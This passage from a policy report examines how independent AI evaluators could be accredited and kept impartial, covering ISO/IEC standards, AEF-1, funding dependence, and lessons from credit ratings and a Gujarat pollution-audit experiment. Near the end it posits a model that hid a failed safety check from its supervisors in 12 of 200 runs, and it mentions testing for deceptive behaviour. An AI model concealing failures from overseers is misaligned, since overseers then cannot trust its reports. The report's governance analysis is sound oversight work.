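A *management system* is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that a company uses to control some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 describes one for AI. Organisations that certify companies against it follow both ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006. The latter adds requirements for AI, such as what auditors must know and how much time they should allow.

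ISO/IEC 17021-1 is much stricter about separating roles than the laboratory standard. Neither a certifier nor any other part of the same legal entity may offer consultancy on management systems. Whoever decides to grant a certificate must not have carried out the audit. The certifier must also examine its finances and sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. A reviewer therefore has good reason to request an income breakdown, even though the standard sets no limit on the share of income that may come from any one client. Certificates normally run for three years with yearly checks, and the certifier keeps its records for the current cycle and one full cycle after that.

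A certificate of this kind describes how a company is organised, but a developer can have an orderly process for assessing risks and still release a dangerous model. The timetable is also slow for this field. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions about AI systems could become misleading within days or weeks.

ISO/IEC 17065 applies to evaluators that certify the AI product itself. The certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or act as a consultant to its clients. As with management systems, the person who makes the certification decision must not have done the evaluation. The certifier must keep records showing that it fulfilled the certification requirements.

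ISO/IEC 17065 also requires a formal mechanism for protecting impartiality, usually a committee, with balanced representation of interested parties. If top managers ignore its advice, the committee may act independently, for example by informing the accrediting body. An AI certifier could put customers, civil society groups and independent researchers on such a committee. A reviewer should read the minutes to see whether the committee has ever disagreed with management, because one that meets once a year just to approve management's presentation offers little protection.

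Product certifiers depend on a *scheme*, a separate document that sets out what the product must achieve. AIUC-1 provides requirements for AI agents, but there is no generally accepted set for declaring a frontier model safe. ISO/IEC 17065 cannot fill that gap, because a certifier could satisfy every governance clause in it while applying a scheme that is far too easy to pass.

### Assurance engagements

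Accountants also give formal opinions on matters other than financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions or security controls. They call this an *assurance engagement*. ISAE 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the main international standard. US accountants use attestation standards from the AICPA, their professional body.

An assurance provider compares the subject with criteria that readers can consult, gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. *Reasonable assurance* means a high but not absolute level of confidence. *Limited assurance* involves less work, and the provider usually concludes that nothing came to light to suggest a material problem. US accountants can also perform *agreed-upon procedures*, in which they carry out a list of checks and report the results without giving an opinion. Evaluators could describe any of these as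 "attestation", so a reviewer should find out which one the applicant provides.

Most of ISAE 3000's independence rules come from the accountants' international code of ethics, which covers shareholdings, loans, family ties, job moves and fees. Evaluators that aren't accounting firms may use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. An experienced outsider must be able to understand the procedures, evidence and main judgments from the working papers.

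The firm also needs a quality system that covers all its engagements. ISQM 1 sets the international requirements, and the AICPA has a close counterpart called SQMS 1. Under ISQM 1, the firm's leaders are accountable for quality, and staff who are subject to independence rules confirm in writing at least once a year that they comply. The firm inspects completed work, looks for the causes of failures and evaluates the whole system annually. Its financial priorities must not lead to poor decisions about which clients to accept. An evaluator that depends on one developer for its survival would find it hard to show that it meets this last requirement, so the reviewer should ask for examples of work it declined.

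None of these accounting standards explains how to test an AI system, and an assurance opinion depends heavily on the criteria behind it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what good performance means. This is sensible when no accepted measure exists. But ISAE 3000 requires neutral criteria, and a client that helps choose them can influence the result without changing the report. The evaluator should therefore record who proposed each criterion and which ones it rejected.

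### AEF-1

AI evaluators wrote AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (version 1, December 2025). According to NPR, lead author Conrad Stosz heads governance at the research nonprofit Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group that publishes the standard. His co-authors include staff of METR and of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing. They know the practical problems well, but they were also writing rules for their own employers.

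According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1's independence rules require people to withdraw from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in the developer being assessed. The rules also include an employment check and require disclosure of whether a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator.

Access is more complicated because the developer controls it. Kalkar and colleagues, citing AEF-1, write that evaluators may need to see a system's intermediate states as well as its final output, and that developers have reportedly withheld information and set extremely short deadlines. An evaluator could accept every condition in AEF-1 and still be unable to meet them on a particular job. A reviewer should find out what the applicant does in that case, and whether it has ever refused an evaluation, narrowed its conclusions or published a description of what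 it could not see.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) gives more detail on transparency. It calls on evaluators who work inside AI companies to be open about their methods, findings, access and the wider terms of the evaluation. They would also keep full editorial control. The ISO/IEC standards, by contrast, make confidentiality the default. Openness has limits in AI evaluation too. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, its Canadian counterpart favours maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold details that could help an attacker, such as biological or cyber datasets.

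AEF-1 has no legal force of its own. It binds an evaluator that agrees in a contract to follow it, or that applies to an accrediting body that requires it. An organisation may belong to the Forum, or have helped write the standard, without having adopted it. An applicant that claims adoption should be able to produce the board's decision, the version it adopted and a list of the evaluations it has applied the standard to.

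Verification is also weak. Since no institution yet accredits frontier evaluators, an applicant can offer at most a report from an outside assessor, probably one it chose and paid for.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that even full compliance would leave serious conflicts of interest. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister and asks their father to invest. The man later gives his sister his shares and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

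Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, that it is lenient about family and friends, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His case about the sister's shares depends partly on how family is defined. In the accountants' code of ethics, "immediate family" means a spouse or dependant, and an adult sister is "close family", so the rule on shareholdings would not cover her if an evaluator used that definition for AEF-1. An accrediting body can close most of these gaps with a longer declaration form and a clear definition of family. In its own letter, the Forum already goes further on control by opposing ownership or governance of embedded evaluators by any frontier AI company.

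Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage, the pressure METR's Rif Saurous described to California's Senate. A longer form won't help much. As long as developers choose their evaluators, a reviewer can only look for signs that the pressure worked, such as critical findings that were in a draft but not in the published report.

### Four strengths of a claim

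An applicant that says it follows ISO/IEC 17025 may have only stated this on its website, or outside experts may have spent a week inspecting its work. Reviewers need to find out which is true and ask for different evidence in each case.

A **statement** that an evaluator follows a standard is easy to make, and some evaluators write the standard themselves. AIQA Global (2026), a firm that rates companies' AI governance, published six "Chicago Principles" in May for judging firms like itself. It claimed in its press release that no public standard had previously defined what makes such assurance credible, although ISO/IEC 42006 and AEF-1 had appeared the year before. The principles are reasonable. One requires methods detailed enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the conclusion, and another requires independent oversight of the firm's methodology. A reviewer could therefore ask AIQA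 Global for a complete set of working papers and the name of the overseer. For any statement, the applicant should supply the edition of the standard, the date of adoption, the services covered and any exceptions.

A **documented self-assessment** goes through the standard clause by clause and lists the evidence for each. It should be dated and signed by a manager who had the authority to fix any shortcomings. The "self-audit" in the FRONTIER Act bill would probably count as one. A reviewer should pick several clauses, especially the awkward ones on money and changes to reports, and ask for the original records. The reviewer should also look more closely at a self-assessment that reports no shortcomings, particularly one from a young organisation.

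In an **outside assessment**, somebody else does the checking. The reviewer needs the full report, because a summary may omit the failures, and should find out:

- who chose and paid the assessor;
- whether the assessor had helped the applicant prepare;
- which projects and records the assessor examined;
- what the applicant did about each nonconformity, meaning each documented failure to meet a requirement.

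An assessor who read policies for two days has provided much weaker evidence than one who followed three evaluations from contract to publication.

**Accreditation for a stated scope** is the strongest claim, but only within that scope. A laboratory accredited to test encryption hardware may never have tested a language model. The reviewer should check the scope, edition and expiry date in the accrediting body's own directory, since an applicant may show an old certificate. The reviewer may also want to request the latest assessment report, any unresolved nonconformities, and evidence that the accrediting body meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for organisations that grant accreditation.

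Applicants also mix up certificates. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that an outside body has checked how the evaluator manages information security, but not its tests. If an applicant says it is "certified to ISO/IEC 17025", the reviewer should find out who issued the document. Recognised bodies normally accredit laboratories to that standard, and a private certificate may carry much less weight.

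Assurance firms only partly fit the top category because accrediting bodies do not normally accredit firms to ISAE 3000 or ISQM 1. Instead, regulators and professional bodies license and inspect accounting firms, which is also why California's AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. The closest equivalent to accreditation is a current licence, the latest inspection or peer review report, and proof that the inspectors looked at assurance work of the relevant kind. That proof matters because a clean inspection of a firm's financial audits is weak evidence about the quality of its first AI engagement.

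### One evaluator with three services

Suppose an evaluator with 40 staff works for one developer for a year. In March it measures how many hacking tasks a new model can complete. In May it examines whether the developer has kept to its safety framework. In September it audits the developer's AI management system and issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The hacking tests are laboratory work, so ISO/IEC 17025 fits. The reviewer would choose a published score and try to trace it back to the raw results, the model version and the person who approved it. The scope of accreditation should name the method and the property it measures. "Testing of AI models" would be too broad, because it would also appear to cover biology and persuasion.

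The right standard for the May audit depends on the kind of report the evaluator will issue. If the framework contains specific promises, such as running certain tests before every release, an inspector can check them one at a time under ISO/IEC 17020. If the evaluator intends to give investors or the public an overall opinion that the developer complied in all material respects, ISAE 3000 is a better fit, and the evaluator would need to meet that standard's ethics and quality rules. A promise to take "appropriate precautions" would be hard to assess under either standard, because the evaluator would have to invent the test for compliance.

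An evaluator's access also limits what it can conclude. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. At the highest level, they could rule out materially significant deception, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. A reviewer should compare the wording of the evaluator's past reports with the access it had for each one. An evaluator that saw only documents the developer selected should not write as if it had searched the developer's systems.

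The September certificate comes under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. The reviewer would check that someone outside the audit team made the certification decision, that the auditors understood AI, and that the organisation does not sell management system consultancy.

Accreditation for one service would leave much of the others unchecked. The laboratory standard does not require a separate person to decide on certificates, and the certification standard does not require an uncertainty estimate for test scores. Accreditation as an inspection body would not show that the hacking test measures hacking ability or that the certifier gave its auditors enough time. The evaluator can hold several accreditations, and an accrediting body might combine some of the visits, but each service needs its own scope and sample of completed work.

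The services can also conflict with each other. If the May audit finds that staff released a model without a required test, the evaluator can report that as an ordinary finding. But if the evaluator also writes a new release procedure for the developer, its certifiers will be judging their colleagues' work in September. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, that advice could count as consultancy, which neither the certifier nor another part of the same legal entity may offer. A reviewer who looked at each service separately might miss this conflict, so the governance review should include a list of everything the evaluator sold to each client.

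Meeting three sets of requirements may be too expensive for a 40-person organisation, which could reasonably drop one service instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with tiers and specialty endorsements, which might let a small evaluator start with its strongest subject and add others later.

### Whether older standards suit frontier models

The general standards were not written with frontier AI models in mind. Even ISO/IEC 42006, which concerns AI, is for certifiers of management systems. Fathom points out that a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books and that a toaster generally behaves the same way from day to day. But an AI system can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may update it during the evaluation. Shea Brown, head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that repeatable tests are very difficult to run on an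 AI agent because it can face so many different situations.

Adan and colleagues cite several studies that found auditors lack common standards, tools and protections. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, issued technical guidance on best practices for automated evaluation of language models.

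Fathom replies that the older professions' institutions, such as standards bodies, accreditation, independence rules and liability frameworks, transfer well even though most of their technical methods do not. Fathom has an interest in this conclusion because it supports laws to create IVOs, but its main point seems right. A reviewer can read an AI evaluator's contracts and lists of shareholdings in the same way as a steel laboratory's.

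Fathom's division is a little too neat, though, because some technical clauses transfer quite well. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that any method it developed itself is fit for its intended use, and to evaluate the uncertainty in its measurements. AI evaluators need to do both, but the standard doesn't tell them how, and an assessor without AI expertise might accept a poor attempt. The scope of accreditation would also have to make clear that it covers, for example, a count of solved hacking puzzles and not a prediction about attacks on real companies.

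Some governance clauses suit AI evaluators less well than they appear to, because they assume a market with many customers. A steel laboratory that offends one manufacturer can usually find others. A frontier AI evaluator may have only five or six possible clients, all of whom will hear how it treated the last one. It can comply with the clause on identifying risks to impartiality by listing "dependence on a few developers", but it can't apply the usual remedy of finding more customers. General standards also give little guidance on free computing credits or early access to models, which may be worth more to an evaluator than its fee.

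An accrediting body can still use the general standards as a base. If an applicant already holds a relevant accreditation, reviewers could accept recent evidence on legal structure, complaints and record-keeping, and spend their time on publication rights, non-cash support, the terms of access and the applicant's chances of being invited back, which these older standards cover poorly. AEF-1 is a better starting point for those matters, provided that the accrediting body adds the missing questions about past jobs, donors and control by competitors.

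## Ownership, funding and personal ties

An evaluator can adopt AEF-1, pass a laboratory inspection and still depend on the company it tests to stay in business. The reviewer therefore lists every tie between the applicant and AI developers, then decides which ones the applicant may keep. Some dependence will always remain, because somebody has to pay for the work. Other industries have long faced the question of who should pay, with mostly discouraging results.

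### Mapping an applicant's interests

If the applicant is a company, the reviewer starts by tracing each shareholding to the people who ultimately benefit from it and checking who can appoint or dismiss directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the reviewer asks who picks its board and which donors could force it to close by withdrawing their funding. The reviewer should also record any investment fund that holds shares in both the evaluator and a developer, even if the fund never attends a meeting, because a bad report on the developer could cost the fund money.

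An applicant's affiliates may have larger interests than the applicant does. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 to set up an evaluation practice. A reviewer of that practice would need to know what Accenture as a whole buys from Anthropic or sells alongside it, since the evaluation fees might be a small part of the relationship.

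The reviewer then lists the applicant's income over about three years, by payer and by type of service. If money arrives through an intermediary, such as a charity or a law firm, the list should name the original source. A breakdown by service would have exposed Arthur Andersen's conflict of interest at Enron, which paid the firm about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues.

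Free support needs its own list, covering model access, computing credits, hardware and office space. According to Adan and colleagues, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for the funded period but only partly controls a provider's free credits, because the provider can withdraw them.

An evaluator may not know how much free support it uses. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had stolen one of its access keys and, over three weeks, used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR explained that the extra usage did not stand out because its staff were used to running very large tests and seeing spurious error messages. A reviewer should therefore ask for the provider's usage statements rather than rely on the applicant's estimate.

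Reviewers also map loans and investments from developers, along with developers' unpaid bills. A developer that owes an evaluator a large sum can put pressure on it much as a lender can. Under the international ethics code for accountants, as amended by IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), an audit firm whose client leaves a significant part of its fees unpaid for a long time has to decide whether the debt amounts to a loan to the client and whether to continue as auditor.

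Advisory work is harder to classify. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, but evaluation itself produces advice. A tester who finds that a filter misses dangerous requests in Swahili will naturally suggest a fix, and under the FRONTIER Act bill, IVOs are expected to recommend corrective action. It seems reasonable to allow recommendations in the evaluation report but bar separately paid work, because an evaluator paid to build the new filter would have a stake in how it performs at the next test.

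The map also has to cover people, including contractors. One of the three investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack was a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A check of METR's own payroll would have missed him. Everyone who tests, signs reports or supervises those who do should declare:

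- shares and stock options in any AI developer, including those left over from an old job;
- relatives who work for a developer or own part of one;
- jobs and consulting work for developers in recent years;
- any job application or offer that is still open.

Some ties involve no money. METR helped invent the approach behind many developers' safety policies, in which a company plans stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. If METR assesses one of those policies, it is partly judging its own idea. Readers should know about this tie, though it is no reason to exclude METR from the work.

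Finally, the reviewer groups all the ties by developer, because ties that may each look harmless on separate forms may together show that nearly everyone who can influence a report has a reason to stay on good terms with the same company. Such ties could include a modest fee, free credits, a director who used to work there and a researcher with a pending application.

### Disclosure, recusal and refusal

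The right response depends mostly on whether the evaluator can isolate the tie. If it belongs to one employee, that person can stay off the job. If it belongs to the whole organisation, there is nobody unaffected to take over, so the evaluator has to turn the work down unless the tie is weak enough for readers to weigh for themselves. An accrediting body could sort the common cases like this:

| Response | Ties that call for it |
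|---|---|
| **Disclosure** in the published report | Free access and credits for the evaluation; a small passive shareholding by a rival developer; a donor with AI shares; an earlier role in designing the approach under assessment |
| **Recusal** of the person concerned | Shares in the developer held by a staff member or close relative; a recent job there; an open job application |
| **Refusal** of the work | Pay that depends on the result; control by the developer or a competitor; paid advice on the practices under assessment; a loan from the developer; a contract that hides who is paying |

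Evaluators already apply some of these rules. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. METR commits more broadly to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

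Recusal works badly at the top of a small organisation. If a founder owns shares in a developer, she can leave the room when colleagues discuss its results, but they will still know that she owns the shares and sets their pay. The reviewer should ask who would sign the report in her place and whether that person works under her. If everyone who could sign does, the evaluator should refuse to evaluate that developer until she sells the shares.

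People who move between developers and evaluators should face a waiting period, which Brundage and colleagues want to apply in both directions. As a benchmark, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 generally bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A long waiting period would deprive evaluators of expertise, since many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained learned it at the companies that train them. Barring new hires from evaluating a former employer for a year, while letting them work on other developers' models, would lose less expertise than a ban on hiring them.

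Disclosure is the weakest of the three responses because it leaves the tie in place. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and co-authors have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, an honest auditor could declare a conflict, try to ignore it and still write a more lenient report.

### Measuring dependence on one developer

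A simple fraction shows how much of an evaluator's money comes from one company:

*dependence = income from the developer and its affiliates ÷ the evaluator's total income*

The reviewer should calculate the share of an evaluator's income that comes from a developer both with and without free support, valuing that support at its market price. For example, if a hypothetical evaluator receives $8.0 million a year in cash, of which $1.0 million comes from one developer, that developer's share is 12.5 per cent. If the developer also gives it free credits worth $0.4 million, the reviewer adds that amount to both the developer's contribution and the evaluator's total income. The developer's share is then $1.4 million of $8.4 million, or 16.7 per cent.

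Those two results fall on either side of a threshold in the accountants' ethics code. The threshold applies to audits of *public-interest entities*, which include listed companies. If one such client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, IESBA requires the firm to consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before the firm issues its opinion. If the review would reduce the threat to an acceptable level, the firm must arrange it.

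After five consecutive years above 15 per cent, the firm must give up the audit. It can continue only if there is a compelling public-interest reason and a regulator or professional body agrees. An outside accountant must then review each year's work before the audit opinion is issued. For clients that are not public-interest entities, the trigger is 30 per cent for five years.

The invented evaluator would stay below the 15 per cent trigger on cash alone. It would exceed the trigger if the computing credits also counted and the position lasted two years. IESBA's definition of audit fees includes "other types of remuneration", but IESBA did not write it with computing credits in mind, so an accrediting body would need its own rule. The rule should also state that fees from a client's affiliates count. An older South African version of the threshold, reproduced by acts.co.za, covers fees from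 "the client and its related entities".

IESBA also compares a client's fees with the firm's total fees, whereas the fraction above uses all income, including donations. If $5.5 million of the invented evaluator's $8.0 million income comes from donors, the developer provides 12.5 per cent of the evaluator's income but 40 per cent of its fees. The lower figure is a fair guide to the evaluator's dependence on the developer if the donors are committed for several years, but the higher one is more accurate if the donations are about to run out.

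Free support from a rival developer can make the fraction misleading. If a second developer gives the evaluator $1.6 million of credits, total income including free support rises to $10.0 million, and dependence on the first developer falls from 16.7 to 14 per cent. But the evaluator now relies more on the AI industry, because the two developers together provide $3.0 million of the $10.0 million, or 30 per cent. A reviewer should record that figure too.

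A strict 15 per cent cap on the share of fees from any one client would be unworkable for an evaluator that depends on fees from frontier developers. Even with six equal clients, each would provide 16.7 per cent, so all of them would exceed the cap. IESBA accepts that a lack of other suitable firms may justify keeping an auditor beyond five years, an exception that would usually apply in frontier AI. The threshold is more useful as a trigger for outside review of the evaluator's reports, although it may be difficult to find a reviewer whom the developer will trust with its secrets.

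### The METR credits and FrontierMath

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it accepted roughly $400,000 of free credits for the experiments. Both practices were its standard policy, and the report discloses them. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* puts the funding commitments that METR raised over six months at about $71 million, so the credits were worth well under 1 per cent of that sum, and METR could probably have bought them itself. It also uses free tokens from several developers for other work, so the total value of the free credits and tokens it receives each year must be higher.

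Paying for access would not have ended METR's dependence on OpenAI, because no other supplier could have sold it what OpenAI provided. OpenAI gave the investigators unusually high usage limits and over a thousand unredacted transcripts. It first invited them for two days, then let them return twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

METR's investigators wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. This disclosure is better evidence of dependence than the $400,000, and a reviewer who only calculated the fraction would miss it. A reviewer could usefully ask METR which passages those judgment calls changed.

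Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without publicly disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake in not being more transparent and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but not to a separate set that Epoch was holding back to check results. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Nat McAleese,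 an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

For six weeks, readers treated FrontierMath as independent without knowing that a leading competitor on the test had paid for it and could see many of the answers. None of this shows that the o3 score was false. METR disclosed its credits in the report, so readers could judge them for themselves. A reviewer should therefore ask every applicant to list any agreements that stop it from naming a funder and to describe what each funder received in return. An accrediting body could reasonably refuse any applicant that still accepts such restrictions.

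### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are the main warning against letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank could take its securities to another agency if the first would not give them the top rating, AAA. Investors relied on the ratings, but many top-rated securities held risky subprime mortgages and lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

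The US government had officially designated these credit rating agencies, and regulators used their ratings, so banks needed a rating but could shop around for it. Accreditation could put AI evaluators in the same position. If a law requires developers to hire an accredited evaluator but lets them choose which one, each developer has a reason to look for the most lenient, and accreditation makes that evaluator's report more convincing.

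The failure came from poor method validity as well as conflicts of interest. The agencies' statistical models badly underestimated how many borrowers might default together. Still, some evidence suggests that payment affected the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

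In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront. A company that disliked the result could no longer withhold the fee, though it could still go elsewhere the next time. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule and keep a list of every evaluation that a developer cancelled or took to a rival. A reviewer who found several cancellations shortly after bad preliminary results would have good reason to check whether developers were shopping around for better ones.

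### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. It tested what happens when a company no longer picks or pays its auditor. Highly polluting factories in Gujarat had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Normally, the factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, took pollution readings and sent a report to the regulator.

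The audit system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the price of taking the readings properly, which suggested that some auditors were not taking them.

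The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. Of these, 233 joined the new system, according to 3ie, a body that funds studies of development programmes, and the rest carried on as before. The researchers changed four things for the plants in the new system:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
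- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures fell just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

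Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports across the two systems and still found the improvement, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest people. This result matters most for a governance review because it shows that contract terms affect what the same people report, so a reviewer can't judge an evaluator's impartiality from its staff's character or its written rules alone.

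It is less clear from the experiment which terms to change, because the researchers introduced all four changes together and could not measure each one's effect. Other evidence in the study suggested that the accuracy payments helped. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in ways that affect each part of the package. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney two weeks later. It could also rerun a hacking test if the developer kept the same version of the model available, but no instrument can check a judgment about a company's safety culture. Random assignment is easier with hundreds of factories than with a handful of developers and evaluators who already know each other. The factories presumably cut their pollution because they expected accurate reports to reach a regulator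 that could close them down. An AI developer that faces no penalty might receive a more accurate report and change nothing.

An accrediting body can still use two of the findings without reorganising the market. It can ask for the estimated cost of each evaluation and examine closely any that sold for less than that. It can also have another team repeat a sample of tests, without telling the applicant in advance which ones.

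### Who should pay

Payment by the developer is the easiest arrangement to expand because the money grows with demand. Apollo Research generally asks for fair market pay, arguing that evaluators should be properly compensated, as they are in more established industries. A fixed fee paid in advance avoids the informal obligations that come with gifts. With outside review above the 15 per cent threshold and a ban on advisory work, developer payment is probably the best arrangement available to most commercial evaluators today.

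A developer that chooses its own evaluator is still free to choose someone else next time. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the advice auditors could sell, but auditors still depended on their clients, according to Brundage and colleagues. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress left it out of the act. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority offers a compromise. It can appoint an independent reviewer itself and make the financial firm under review pay.

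Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. A law would require AI companies to pay into a pooled fund, on a sliding scale based on workload, and the fund's administrator would choose an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among those with adequate skills, staff and security. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The evaluator would receive its money in stages as it completed the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

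The proposal is close to the Gujarat arrangement, and its protected reserve for repeating evaluations could pay for something like the back-checks. But an evaluator that worked only for the fund would depend on one payer for all its income and might avoid findings that embarrassed the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an expert committee with fixed-term members oversee the assignments, and they would bar companies and evaluators from governing the fund. However, they would place the administrator under the body that decides which evaluators qualify, so an evaluator that fell out with that body could lose both its status and its income. Two of the four authors work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could benefit from such a fund.

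The precedents for a pooled fund are only partly reassuring. Listed companies pay compulsory fees to fund the PCAOB, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, yet the Board relies on Meta to top up the trust. A voluntary AI fund would have the same weakness, because its largest contributor could threaten to leave. Making contributions compulsory would require legislation, which no legislature has yet passed.

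With public funding, an evaluator does not have to ask developers for money. Public funding can also be combined with industry money, as when the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees oversee and review the institute's research independently of both funders. But government money depends on budgets and elections, and a government has its own interests if it wants its AI industry to grow or buys AI for its departments. The reviewer should enter a public grant on the map like any other income and find out whether the ministry behind it also promotes or buys AI.

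Philanthropy gives evaluators the most freedom from developers' fees, but it also makes them compete for donors. METR relies on it for most of its income. Its founder, Beth Barnes, acknowledged in a forum post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, especially given how much AI companies pay. At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. It now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

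The stricter rule does not cover donors who own AI shares but work elsewhere, a gap that Bak-Coleman identified in AEF-1. A foundation with a large holding in one developer could gain from a harsh report on that developer's rival. A reviewer can have the applicant ask its largest donors to declare their AI holdings, and can note on the map any that refuse.

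## Control over findings and protection for staff

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 200 times and finds that in 12 of the runs it hid a failed safety check from its supervisors. Several people have a chance to change this result, delay it or bury it before the public reads it:

- **The assessed developer, before the test.** It negotiates which models and records the evaluator sees. Under a narrower contract, the 200 runs might never have happened.
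- **The evaluator's managers.** A team leader can discard the 12 runs as faulty, or an editor can replace "6 per cent of runs" with "rare cases".
- **The developer, after the test.** It can demand cuts to the draft, or take so long to comment that the model goes on sale first.
- **The evaluator's board.** It can hold the report back until a client has renewed its contract.
- **Funders.** A grant agreement may let a donor approve publications, and a donor without that right can still telephone the director.

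Changes of wording are the hardest to judge. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They say that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. That may well be right, but moving an alarming result from the first page to an appendix would change what most readers learn, even with every fact still in the report. A reviewer who compares drafts with published reports should look for changes of order and tone as well as missing findings, and ask who wanted each change.

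### The board, the signature and dissent

A board needs power over the budget, the choice of director and the kinds of work the evaluator accepts, but it does not need power to edit findings. The reviewer should read the bylaws to see whether the board has that power, and the minutes to see whether it has used it. A sensible rule would let board members see a report early only to check for legal risk, and would require them to request any changes in writing.

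Board membership matters most when something goes wrong inside the organisation. If the board consists of the founder and two of her friends, a tester who thinks the founder buried a result has no independent board member to appeal to. At least one board member should have no management job and no close ties to the managers.

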